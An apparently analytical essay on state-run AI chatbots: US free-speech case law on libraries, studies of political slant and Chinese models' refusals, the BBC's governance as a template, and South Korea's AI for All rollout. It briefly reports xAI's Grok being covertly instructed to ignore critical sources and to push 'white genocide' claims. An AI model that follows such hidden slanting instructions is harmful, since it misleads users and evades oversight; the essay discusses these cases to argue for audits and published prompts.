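American law has two rules for such cases, and they lead to opposite results. Viewpoint neutrality bars the government from favouring or penalising private speech for the opinion it expresses. The government speech doctrine lets the state choose its own message when it speaks for itself, so a health department can campaign against smoking without also paying for advertisements that promote it. Most disputes are about which rule applies.

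### Filters on library computers

A 2000 law required libraries that took federal money for internet access to install filters. The filters had to block obscene images and child pornography and, when children were using the computers, images harmful to minors. They also blocked many harmless sites. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), but without a majority opinion.

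Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that librarians must judge content to build a collection. A library does not buy books to give every author a platform, and he thought the same was true of its internet terminals. He concluded that courts should not hold librarians to the strict rules that protect speakers in a public park.

The other two votes came from Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, who gave weight to an adult's ability to ask a librarian to unblock a site or switch off the filter. Kennedy added that a user who could not get this done without much delay might have a valid claim. By his reasoning, a state model's refusal is easier to defend if the user can see it and quickly get it lifted. But some people will be too embarrassed to ask, which was also the objection to making people request communist mail.

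### Seventeen books in Llano County

Llano County, Texas, has about 21,000 people and three library branches. In 2021 residents complained about children's books such as *I Broke My Butt!*, and later about books on race, sexuality and gender. The library director removed 17 titles, including *Caste*, Isabel Wilkerson's study of American racism. She testified that this was ordinary "weeding", in which librarians discard worn, outdated or little-used books. The head librarian testified that most of the removals broke the county's weeding rules, and the county's lawyers did not cross-examine her. Another librarian lost her job after refusing to remove the books.

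Seven library users sued, and a trial judge ordered the books back onto the shelves. In May 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that order by ten votes to seven in *Little v. Llano County*. Judge Kyle Duncan gave two reasons. The first, which all ten judges in the majority accepted, was that the right to receive information bars the government from coming between a reader and another speaker but does not oblige it to supply information itself. Anyone who wanted the books could buy or borrow them elsewhere.

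Only seven of the ten accepted his other reason, that a library's choice of books is government speech. On this view, writers speak through their books, while the library expresses the opinion that "these books are worth reading". Seven votes out of 17 are not a majority, so this reasoning is not binding precedent (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

Duncan's best practical argument is that judges cannot reliably tell good reasons for removing a book from bad ones. A librarian who discards a book as inaccurate is often rejecting its viewpoint too. The library users' lawyer even argued that a library that disliked the opinions of a former Ku Klux Klan leader could not remove his racist book for that reason.

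Judge Stephen Higginson replied for the seven dissenters that courts examine motives all the time, and that an earlier rule against politically motivated removals had caused little litigation in thirty years. He would not have made a library buy any particular book, but he would have stopped officials from removing one to keep its ideas from the public. Judge James Ho, who sided with Duncan, found this distinction arbitrary, since an agency that may not fire people because of their race may not refuse to hire them for it either. Ho's objection has some merit, but Higginson is more persuasive about motive, because the evidence in this case included emails, testimony and a list of books that campaigners had sent to officials.

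The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. That leaves the ruling in force in three states without endorsing it. Other courts are still divided:

- In 2024 the Eighth Circuit rejected the idea that removing school library books is government speech. In April 2026 it nevertheless upheld an Iowa ban on school library books that describe sex acts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books* (2026) quotes its reasoning that a school library is part of the curriculum, so restrictions need only a reasonable link to legitimate educational aims.
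- A Florida trial judge refused in 2025 to treat removals from school libraries as government speech, a decision that EveryLibrary's *Florida Right to Read Decision is a Positive Far Beyond the State* welcomed. Florida appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and Jensen (2026), in *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, described the case as still undecided in late August.

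When the appeal judges asked, Florida's lawyers said that under the government speech doctrine a school library could legally stock only Republican authors, or only pamphlets for one candidate (Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026)).

### A missing report

Suppose a government plans a reservoir, and the state's model describes the reservoir's benefits fully but never mentions a published engineering report that predicts leaks. A resident sues after a leaked message shows that a ministry official told the operator to keep the report out of the model's answers.

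She would lose under the reasoning of the ten Llano judges, even with the leaked message, because she wants information from the government and can read the report elsewhere. The seven who accepted the government speech argument would add that the operator may decide which sources are worth mentioning.

The argument that people can look elsewhere is weaker for a model than for a library. A reader who cannot find *Caste* on the shelf knows that it is missing, but someone who reads a fluent answer about the reservoir doesn't notice that it leaves out a report she has never heard of, so she has no reason to look for it.

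The dissenters would ask whether officials mainly wanted to keep the idea from the public, and the leaked message would be strong evidence that they did. But if the report had never been in the training data, she would probably lose under their rule too, just as a library user cannot force the library to buy a book. The difference between removing a source and never acquiring it is less clear for models, because a new version may no longer reflect thousands of sources even though nobody decided to drop them. The dissenters' rule would work best for instructions that people add to a finished model.

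If courts accepted Florida's argument, even a model that recommended only the governing party's candidates might survive a free speech claim, but other laws could still forbid it. Congress regularly bans agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005 its auditors found that the Education Department had broken this ban by secretly paying a commentator to promote the department's policies. But this type of law relies mainly on auditors to enforce it, and does little for a resident who wants a better answer from the model.

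In October 2026, the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida school board members must testify about why they removed particular books. Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says* explains that legislative privilege covers the adoption of a removal policy but not its application to individual titles. Waagmeester (2026), in *School board members can be deposed for removing library books*, reports that the court considered decisions about individual titles administrative. By analogy, officials might not have to explain a general policy on which sources a government-run model uses, but they might have to explain an order to leave out one report.

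### The user's own speech

People use general-purpose models to write job applications, complaints, sermons and campaign leaflets, which they send under their own names. A state that helps them do this looks more like a city lending out a meeting hall than like a librarian choosing books. Lawyers call a place that the government opens for private speech a public forum, and officials may not discriminate by viewpoint there.

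The Supreme Court's test for government speech comes from a 2022 case about a Boston flagpole. The city had let private groups raise flags of their choice, then refused a Christian one. The justices considered the history of that kind of expression, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the government had controlled the message. Boston had exercised almost no control, so the flags were private speech and the refusal was unlawful.

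The test gives mixed results for a model. Governments have no long tradition of speaking through chatbots, and nobody who receives a cover letter written by a government-run model would read it as a statement by the government. In a 2017 trademark case, the Court said that if the government endorsed every name it registered, it would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". The same would be true of a model that argues for rent control in one conversation and against it in the next, if its output counted as the government's speech. On the other hand, the operator of a model has far more control over its words than Boston had over the flags.

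*Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001) fits government-run AI models better than the library or broadcasting cases do. Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people but barred them from challenging welfare laws. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction 5–4 because the lawyers spoke for their clients, even though the government paid them. A government-run model does similar work when it drafts a tenant's appeal.

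This argument applies much better to drafting than to factual answers. If the model helps residents write letters in favour of the reservoir, it should help opponents write theirs equally well. But a resident who asks whether the dam is safe is not expressing a view of her own, and she would get a worse answer if the model had to treat every opinion alike. Many requests mix the two, such as "explain why this dam is unsafe".

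Courts already make a similar division inside libraries. In *Spiehs v. Morgan*, Bacharach (2026) accepted that a city may designate a library building as a public forum but still ban signs there so that people can read in peace. Duncan accepted that a room for public poetry readings might be a forum, but not the bookshelves. A legislature could make the same division for a government-run AI model by requiring viewpoint neutrality when the model drafts text and accuracy when it gives information. The statute could still let the operator refuse whole categories, such as campaign advertising, provided the rule applied to every party.

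### How slanted are models now?

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions, and collected about 180,000 judgements. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-wing slant overall. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

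These results measure what readers perceive, and a correct answer can seem slanted to someone who believes otherwise. They still matter to a government that wants the whole population to trust its service. They also show that a short instruction can shift answers across many subjects, so whoever writes it has a lot of power.

In research published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu studied state influence more directly by asking four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Most of the models are now old, but the comparison shows that a government can influence a model without owning it. China's rules for AI services require private companies to uphold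 "core socialist values".

A model can also become slanted without anyone ordering it. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They traced part of the effect in Chinese to state media in the training data. A model trained to be good at a small national language could likewise learn from many ministry press releases, because governments publish much of the text available in that language.

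### The American order on "unbiased" AI

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

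The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the conditions. An agency that needs more can ask for the model's standing instructions, its results on bias tests, and details of any changes made by a reseller. The guidance advises against demanding sensitive technical material such as the model's weights.

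Asking for documents is more practical than having officials approve answers one at a time, and the exception for judgements that users can see encourages suppliers to be open. The weakness is that officials apply the standard. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of ideological dogma, so a supplier could reasonably guess that officials will look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant. The guidance sets no common test or pass mark to correct that impression. A company that fears losing federal work might adjust the model it sells to everyone.

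The order would also do little for users of a public model. It governs purchases, so it could bind a company that sold a federal agency a model for a public service. But like most presidential orders, it gives nobody a right to sue, and the agency that bought the model would decide whether its answers were neutral.

### Why neutrality has no single meaning

Suppose 70 per cent of the public supports a cap on rents and 80 per cent of economists oppose it. A model could give both sides equal space, or give more to either the popular view or the economists' view. An operator could call any of these choices neutral. The economists know more than the public about how a cap affects building, but their training does not establish how much a current tenant's security should count against a future tenant's chance of finding a flat.

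Refusing to answer is not neutral either, because it helps whoever benefits from the public knowing less. Even the choice of a name can favour one side. Most unionists call Northern Ireland's second city Londonderry, and most nationalists call it Derry. Under the BBC's style guide, journalists use Londonderry at first mention and may use Derry afterwards. Either side may dislike this rule, but both can look it up and check whether journalists follow it.

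Other questions have a correct answer. A model that gave the claim that vaccines cause autism as much space as the evidence against it would mislead people who relied on it. A general duty to be neutral is therefore too demanding for some questions and wrong for others. A legislature can achieve more by imposing narrower duties that an outsider can check.

### Duties an auditor can check

Equal quality is the easiest to measure. An auditor can ask the model the same 500 questions about benefits, taxes and health in every national language and have fluent speakers mark the answers. If the model gets 470 right in the majority language and 405 in a minority one, the operator has a clear fault to fix. The auditor can also compare answers for users of different ages or religions. Some differences are legitimate, since a pensioner and a student qualify for different benefits, so the markers need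 to know the eligibility rules.

The operator should also publish the standing instructions it gives the model before each conversation, usually called the system prompt. Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show why. In February 2025 users found that its chatbot, Grok, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts.

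Publishing the prompt reveals only part of what shapes a model, because training can produce the same slant without any instruction in the prompt. Someone also has to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. A log of each change to the prompt, the training data and the filters, including who asked for it and why, would help with both problems, and an auditor could compare the model's answers before and after each change. If the law made the operator record every request from a ministry, the resident in the reservoir case would not have to wait for a leak. A few entries, such as those that describe a way around a safety filter, might have to stay secret for a time, but the auditor should still see them.

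Symmetric tests measure political slant more directly. The auditor writes pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take, such as a speech for the reservoir and a speech against it. Suppose she sends 400 pairs, and in 40 of them the model helps one side and refuses the other. An even-handed model would refuse each side about 20 times. If 33 of the 40 refusals fall on the government's critics, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is less than one in 10,000. A model can also write a better speech for one side than for the other, so readers who do not know the purpose of the test can score the speeches for quality.

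Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Llama 4 in 66 per cent. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers, so the small differences near the top mean little. Anthropic also released the test for others to run, and a public operator should do the same. Some of the questions would have to stay secret until after each round, or the operator could train the model to pass.

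Someone still has to choose the pairs of opposing requests. A request to argue that the earth is flat can be paired with one to argue that it is round, but the model should not treat the two claims as equally accurate. Pairs also suit a country with two large parties better than one with seven. Because these choices are political, a minister should not make them alone.

### The BBC's charter, money and regulator

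Britain has tried to solve this problem by setting up the BBC as a public body at a distance from ministers. Its Royal Charter, a formal grant from the Crown, defines its mission and how it is run, regulated and funded. The current charter took effect in 2017. Ofcom, an outside regulator that also oversees postal services, enforces the BBC's content standards.

The main standard for news is "due impartiality". Under Ofcom's code, "due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme does not have to give every view equal time or include every argument. A discussion of rents needs the views of both landlords and tenants, but a report on the shape of the earth does not need to include the view that it is flat. In 2018 Ofcom found that BBC radio had broken the related duty of accuracy because an interviewer had not sufficiently challenged a former minister's false claims about climate change.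 Applying the standard requires judgement, and Ofcom makes that judgement rather than the broadcaster or a minister.

Most of the BBC's money comes from a licence fee, which households pay if they watch live television or the BBC's streaming service. The fee has been £180 a year since April 2026. Ministers set it for several years at a time, so they cannot easily punish the BBC for a single programme by cutting its next budget. They can still put financial pressure on the BBC when they next set the fee. In 2022 the government froze the fee for two years, during which inflation passed 10 per cent.

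American public broadcasting had weaker protection. Congress approved its federal money two years in advance to limit political influence, but advance funding can only delay cuts by a legislature determined to make them. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused the main networks of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved. The corporation that distributed the money then closed.

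The BBC's charter expires on 31 December 2027, and the UK government's *Britain's story the next chapter* opened a review of what should replace it. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website promised a White Paper of firm proposals in 2026 and a new charter by 1 January 2028. In March 2026 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, said that the next charter would be permanent, and called the current system of renewal every ten years "bizarre" (Sledge (2026), in *BBC charter to be taken out of voters' hands*). The BBC had asked for this change. Each renewal gives the government of the day a chance to threaten the whole organisation.

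A permanent charter would not settle the argument about who runs the BBC, because the government chooses the chair and has a say in several other board seats. Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government had selected as chair, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed helping Johnson to arrange a loan of up to £800,000. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* argues that ministers have used both charter renewal and appointments to interfere in the BBC. The BBC has called for an end to government-appointed board members. The broadcasting union Bectu also wants no political appointees on the board, according to the trade publication IBC.

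A public AI operator could copy most of this structure. A statute could give it a lasting mission, multi-year funding and a board that ministers do not choose, perhaps with members nominated by universities, courts and user groups. The funding would need to be set by a formula so that it rises with use.

The regulator's job would differ more. A BBC programme goes out to everyone at once, so viewers can complain about the same broadcast and Ofcom can watch it. A model gives millions of private answers, and few users know when theirs is unusual. A regulator that waited for complaints would miss most faults, so it would have to run the language tests and paired prompts itself. It could still investigate individual complaints, which would give the resident in the reservoir case the remedy that the Llano ruling would deny her.

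### "Central government AI"

David Sacks, who was the Trump administration's AI adviser when the 2025 order came out, argued against state control of AI in a post on 5 June 2026. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that Sacks was responding to Bernie Sanders's bill for a government stake in AI companies. Sacks told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency to worry more about a central government AI, which would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". He predicted that it would "curate reality", rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

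Sacks was warning against government ownership of the leading companies. Like Adam Thierer's free-speech argument, his warning is weaker against a public model that competes with private ones. But Sacks also described a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, and that part of his argument also counts against his own side's policies. A government that buys from a few companies and judges their neutrality can influence what millions of people read, even if it owns no shares in those companies.

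Advocates of public AI had considered the danger before Sacks wrote. Sanders and colleagues argued in 2024 that power over public models must go to democratic institutions that act in good faith and uphold constitutional principles. They accepted that no model can satisfy everyone, and wanted one that protects minority rights under majority rule. They also pointed out that private models already reflect someone's interests, usually those of the companies that build them.

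That answers the claim that only public models would be under someone's control. The same proposal is less convincing on independence, because it lists "political oversight" as an advantage of a public agency. It does not say how to let a legislature read audits and set general rules while preventing ministers from intervening over individual answers. A charter, an independent board and a public log of ministers' requests would help. A determined majority could repeal all three, but it would have to do so publicly.

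These safeguards protect the model's answers, but Sacks also worried about surveillance and about officials who might tie benefits to behaviour. An operator could pass every test of political balance and still give its users' questions to the welfare office. Preventing that requires confidentiality rules like those for sealed letters, and a legal ban on using a person's questions to the model when deciding what the state owes her.

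## South Korea's AI for All: free access for the whole population

South Korea plans to open a general-purpose AI service to its whole population on 15 December 2026. The state supplies much of the computing, and three groups of companies run the service. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026) announced the project on the government's website in July and promised that anyone in the country could use it free and without limits. In early December the services were still in beta testing, and President Lee Jae-myung had begun to argue against making them free.

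About 23 million South Koreans, or 44.5 per cent of the population, use generative AI. Many of them use the free versions of foreign products, while roughly a third of the population uses no AI, according to Jang (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *"Different from foreign governments"*. The government wants to reduce both the reliance on foreign products and the gap between people who use AI and people who don't. Foreign suppliers can raise their prices or end a service whenever they choose, according to Koh's announcement. A month before the announcement, the American order that cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models had shown that a foreign government can end a service too.

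### Three operators

The Ministry of Science and ICT chose consortiums led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants on 28 August, as Nam (2026) reports in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. SK Telecom and KT are telephone companies, and Kakao runs KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Each consortium includes AI developers and other businesses, such as banks, card companies and online shops.

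In the presentation round, the ministry gave up to 50 points for convenience and for plans to win and keep users, 30 for quality and stability, and 20 for helping the domestic AI industry. It kept the scores and ranking secret at the applicants' request. According to Ahn and Jung (2026), in iNews24's *The main game begins for AI for All*, the ministry gave the top-ranked consortium 256 advanced chips and the other two 128 each. Anyone who learns which consortium received 256 chips will therefore know which came first.

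*AI for All launches on the 15th* (Kim, 2026, ZDNet Korea) describes how the three services reach people in different ways. SK Telecom's service answers phone calls and text messages, Kakao's works inside KakaoTalk, and KT's also runs on television sets. Offering several channels is a practical way to meet a duty of access, because an elderly person who has never installed an app can dial a number. A website alone would reach mostly people who already use AI.

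Ministries and local governments also plan to connect 46 public services to the chatbots, 31 of them this year, including tax advice, patent searches and electronic certificates. SK Telecom intends to issue 83 kinds of certificate through the government's online portal. Agents that could book a train or apply for a benefit for the user will mostly come in 2027.

South Korea has also tried to build AI services inside government, with less success. In July the science ministry set up a unit to develop them with its own staff. It advertised 26 specialist posts and expects to fill seven, according to iNews24's *Opposition seeks to cut AI unit's entire budget* (Seo, 2026). The normal pay ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won a year, less than the average for an AI developer with more than 12 years' experience. Pay limits like these give a government a strong reason to use contractors.

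### The domestic-model rules

Operators must run at least half of the service on Korean models that meet the government's standard for independent development. At least 30 per cent of use must go to Korean models made by other companies. Operators may also make limited use of foreign models, but the state will not pay for that part.

Jang describes the first rule's 50 per cent as a share of use, while Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, describes it as a share of the models. If the rule counts models, an operator with two Korean models and two foreign ones could comply while sending most questions to the foreign ones. The effect of the 30 per cent rule is clearer, since no operator can send more than 70 per cent of its traffic to its own model.

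That limit on self-preference resembles the rules that made railways connect with other lines. But the operators still decide which competitors to use. SK Telecom and KT both chose models from the start-ups Upstage and Motif Technologies, and SK Telecom and Kakao both chose models from LG. A developer that no operator picked has no right to join, however good its model. If the ministry wants the quota to open the market, it could publish a test and require operators to consider any Korean model that passes.

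A quota can also lower quality. Suppose an operator's own model answers legal questions best, but the operator is short of its 30 per cent quota near the end of the month. It then has a reason to send some tenants' questions to a weaker model. Labelling each answer with the model that produced it would at least let users and auditors notice the switch.

Naver, the largest Korean internet platform, did not take part. It said it preferred to focus on its existing AI business, which already includes free services. It was reportedly also concerned that the tight timetable and the duty to use other companies' models would make the return on its investment too low. In January the government had dropped Naver from a separate project to develop national foundation models, because of doubts about whether its HyperCLOVA X model was independent enough. If officials applied the same standard to AI for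 All, HyperCLOVA X might not have counted towards the 50 per cent, and Naver would have had to build much of the service on its competitors' models.

Naver's absence weakens the scheme as a universal service, because many people already search and shop on Naver. It also gives residents who dislike the official services a free domestic alternative.

### Eligibility and identity

Koh's phrase "anyone in the country" covers more people than "all Koreans" or "all citizens", the phrases used in most press reports. The difference matters to the more than two million foreigners who live in South Korea. A migrant worker with an unpaid wage claim may need more help with Korean forms than most citizens do, so the rules should state that residents of any nationality qualify.

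Neither Koh's announcement nor Jang's account of the call for operators describes an identity check for ordinary questions. SK Telecom plans to use PASS, the phone companies' identity app, for official certificates. A check is reasonable there because nobody should be able to order a neighbour's family records, but operators have less reason to require one for a question about removing a stain. PASS relies on a phone contract in the user's own name, which some children, elderly people and migrants do not have. They will need another way to prove their identity, such as visiting a local office.

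### What happens to the data

Lee has presented the project partly as a way to keep data in the country. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he told a cabinet meeting on 1 December, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). He proposed a "data dividend", an economic benefit for people who share records of how they use AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, suggested loyalty points.

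Keeping data in the country protects it from foreign companies and governments, but not from South Korean ones. The services will detect people's locations, and SK Telecom also plans to use medical records to give health information. One planned public service identifies children and teenagers in crisis, which may mean someone acts on what a child has typed. These uses could all be useful, but each needs a rule about who sees the information.

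The agency that supervises the operators was still discussing privacy and safety measures with them less than three weeks before the launch, according to Financial News' *AI assistants by phone, portal and KakaoTalk* (Choi and Yoon, 2026). South Korea's general privacy law covers the companies anyway, but it was not written for a chatbot that connects to tax, health and welfare services. The confidentiality rules suggested by the law on sealed letters would go further.

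The data dividend would at least require users' permission. But people who need the money would feel the most pressure to accept, so poorer users would probably give up more of their privacy. The operators should offer the same quality and quota to people who refuse to share their data, and should exclude medical and legal conversations from any reward.

### Advertising and favoured partners

Koh and Jang mention no rule on advertising. A ban on banner adverts would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would not stop a chatbot from favouring its operator's business partners. KT's consortium includes Zigbang, which lists flats, and Musinsa, which sells clothes. KT also works with Danawa, a price-comparison site, and plans to let people compare products and look for homes in the same chat.

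Suppose a user asks for a two-room flat near her work, and KT's model shows her six from Zigbang but omits a cheaper one on a competing site. No one has paid for an advert, and she doesn't know the cheaper flat exists. KT is in much the same position as the railway that owned a coal mine, because it runs a public service and has partners who profit from the answers. The ministry could require operators to label partners' listings and let competing sites connect on the same terms. Kakao plans a marketplace where outside developers can offer their own agents, so it will need such a rule too.

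### Duties the announcements leave out

Koh's announcement and Jang's account include no duty to treat users equally, no grounds for refusing a request, no right to appeal a suspension, and no minimum quality that operators must maintain after launch. The agreements that the ministry planned to sign with the operators in September may contain such terms, but users can rely on those terms only if the ministry publishes them.

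The government has taken some steps that could lead to real duties. It scheduled a closed-door first check of the services for 16 October, according to Kim (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *Government's first check of AI for All*. By December it had a "red team", which attacks the services to find weaknesses, and it was forming a group to collect public feedback. A feedback group can spot common faults, but users would still need a body that can order SK Telecom to restore someone's account.

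The gap is clearest in quality. AsiaOne quotes Bae as saying that the technology will be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid services. Kim (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *President Lee opposes free AI for All*, reports that he claimed 90 per cent or more. Neither report names a test. A service could score 90 per cent as high as a competitor on general knowledge and still get half the legal questions wrong that the competitor answers correctly. A published list of tasks, like the evolving standard suggested by telephone law, would let people check the minister's claim.

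The quality scores the ministry gave in August do not solve this, because they were for plans and demonstrations. An operator that later moved users to a weaker model would keep its contract unless the terms provided otherwise.

### How many people can 512 chips serve?

Nam estimated in July how many people one operator could serve with 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. According to Nvidia's tests, one B200 can generate about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters. At that rate, 256 chips can generate about 2.56 million tokens a second.

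Nam assumed that each user asks four questions a day and gets a 500-token answer to each, or 2,000 tokens a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 0.023 tokens a second. But people ask more questions in the evening than overnight, and Nam assumed that peak demand is six times the average, so the operator needs capacity for about 0.139 tokens a second per user. Dividing 2.56 million tokens a second by 0.139 gives about 18.4 million daily users.

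The government later granted the three operators a total of 512 chips. On the same assumptions, the chips could serve about 37 million people a day, or seven in ten residents.

The ministry's own estimate is far lower than Nam's 72,000 users per chip. In September its AI policy planning chief said that about 2,000 B200 chips could support some 10 million daily users, or about 5,000 per chip (Seo, 2026, *Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion won into AI next year*, iNews24).

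| B200 chips | Daily users, Nam's assumptions | Daily users, ministry's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.4 million | 1.3 million |
| 512 | 37 million | 2.6 million |
| 2,000 | 144 million | 10 million |

Part of the difference probably comes from model size. SK Telecom's main model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Llama 3.3. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, so A.X K2 need not be ten times slower, but it will still need more computing. Real conversations also run longer than four short questions, and Nam warned that his figure depended on short, simple queries and highly optimised models. The ministry's ratio seems the safer guide, since it describes the service the ministry is paying for.

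At that ratio, the 512 chips would serve one resident in twenty. Kakao alone aims for 5 million monthly users by the end of December and 10 million by the end of 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). If a fifth of the first 5 million used it on a given day, Kakao would need about 200 chips. It has either 128 or 256 from the state, plus any it adds itself. Operators have to match the government's support with their own money.

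### What "unlimited" requires

An agent working through a long task can easily use a million tokens in a day, the same as 500 of Nam's ordinary users combined. The comparison slightly exaggerates how much computing the agent uses, because much of its total is text it reads, which takes less computing than text it writes.

Suppose 10 million people use AI for All every day, and 1 per cent of them run such agents. Those 100,000 people would need 100 billion tokens a day, and the other 9.9 million would need about 20 billion. On Nam's assumptions, 512 chips can supply about 74 billion tokens a day if everyone follows the usual daily pattern. The agents alone would exceed that capacity, so people with simple questions, such as when a bus leaves, would have to wait.

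One remedy is to queue longer jobs. The operator could answer short questions at once and promise the rest by morning. This would use capacity that is needed at the busiest hour but idle at other times. Running constantly, 512 chips could generate about 442 billion tokens a day, enough for everybody in the example if the agents worked mostly at night. But queuing only shifts demand to other hours. If the chips turn out to be 14 times slower, as the ministry's ratio may imply, they will produce about 31 billion tokens a day, well short of the 120 billion needed.

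Operators can also use **smaller models**. SK Telecom has one with 7 billion parameters, which might serve roughly ten times as many people per chip as a 70-billion-parameter model. It would be good enough for many everyday questions, but Nam notes that it could struggle with complex ones and with connecting to public services. Users should be able to see when the operator switches them to the smaller model and to wait for the larger one if they prefer.

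A **fair-use limit** is the most direct solution. Two of the three operators are phone companies, which already run similar limits on "unlimited" data plans that slow down after a certain amount. If AI for All gave everyone 100,000 tokens a day at full speed, an ordinary user would need only a fiftieth of the allowance. The 100,000 agent users would take 10 billion tokens a day at full speed instead of 100 billion, and the rest of their work could run when chips are idle. People who need more for a good reason, such as a blind student who has the model read whole textbooks aloud, could apply for a larger allowance.

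The last option is to spend more money. The government proposed 250 billion won, a little under $200 million, for AI for All in 2027. That is 25,000 won per person for 10 million daily users. At the same rate, serving all 23 million current users of generative AI every day would cost 575 billion won. Falling chip costs would reduce that, but AI agents could easily increase it by more.

The best rule seems to combine no limit on ordinary questions, a published full-speed allowance for heavy work, and a queue for anything beyond that allowance. This would break the literal promise of unlimited use but keep the part that matters to most people, and nobody would lose access because someone else left an agent running. The ministry should publish the rule before the first shortage, since operators who improvise one may favor their most profitable customers.

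The data dividend would make rationing harder. Lee wants frequent users to get larger rewards because their use produces training data. If the reward grows with the number of tokens used, some people will run pointless tasks to earn it, and taxpayers will pay for both the computing and the reward points. A flat reward for each person who agrees to share their data would avoid this.

### Free, or paid and refunded?

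At the cabinet meeting two weeks before the launch, Bae named free access as the service's first advantage. Lee disagreed, arguing that people place little value on free things, so users should pay something even if they get it all back. Choi (2026), in the Electronic Times' *Lee "opposes free"*, expects the government to discuss refunds in local currency, which people can spend only at shops in their area. Lee also suggested giving residents coupons to spend with the operator of their choice, saying that companies with guaranteed support have no reason to work hard. The day after the meeting, Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December* still described the aim as free access.

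Lee is right that guaranteed payments weaken competition, but charging people and refunding them seems a poor solution. People with little money still have to pay up front, and some people will never claim the refund. America's Lifeline discount reaches fewer than a quarter of eligible households, partly because they must apply. People who do not use AI yet are the most likely to drop out, and they are the ones the programme is most meant to attract.

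Coupons are a better idea, but their design would affect how operators treat people. Suppose each resident gets a coupon worth 25,000 won a year. An ordinary user in Nam's example needs 730,000 tokens a year, while someone who runs an agent every day needs 365 million. The operator receives 25,000 won for each, so it has an incentive to attract the first and slow down the second. If the government paid per token instead, operators would earn more from longer answers. The scheme therefore needs to require operators to accept every resident who presents a coupon, and the coupon needs to buy a fixed allowance from any operator.

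The coupons would also let people leave an operator whose answers they distrusted. A slant in one of three official services does less harm than a slant in a single national model. But all three operators answer to the same ministry, so an official could make the same request of each. A public log of such requests would be as useful here as for a state-run model.

### Money after 2026

For 2026, the government supplies chips and the operators contribute matching funds. When the call opened, the form and amount of support from 2027 were still to be settled in talks with other ministries and the National Assembly. The September budget proposal then included the 250 billion won, partly to rent about 2,000 chips. Son (2026), in the Electronic Times' *Citizens' participatory budget reaches a record*, reports the same sum for nationwide AI use, apparently the same money. It made up more than 80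 per cent of a budget category meant for projects that citizens propose.

The government has not promised permanent funding. In July the presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said the state would carry the early risk and step back once the market could sustain itself (Choi, 2026, *The government leaves once the market works*, Electronic Times). This is a sensible way to launch an industry but a weak basis for universal service, because a market can flourish while some people are still too poor, too old or too remote from its main customers to be profitable to serve.

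Choi and Yoon list keeping the service free after state support ends among the project's unsolved problems. An operator that loses its subsidy could charge, sell advertising, use more of its customers' data or close. The agreements could require the operator to give a year's notice, let people move their saved work elsewhere, and keep the telephone service running until another company takes over. Without such terms, callers with no smartphone could lose the service first, as elderly and disabled Danes did when the state stopped delivering letters.

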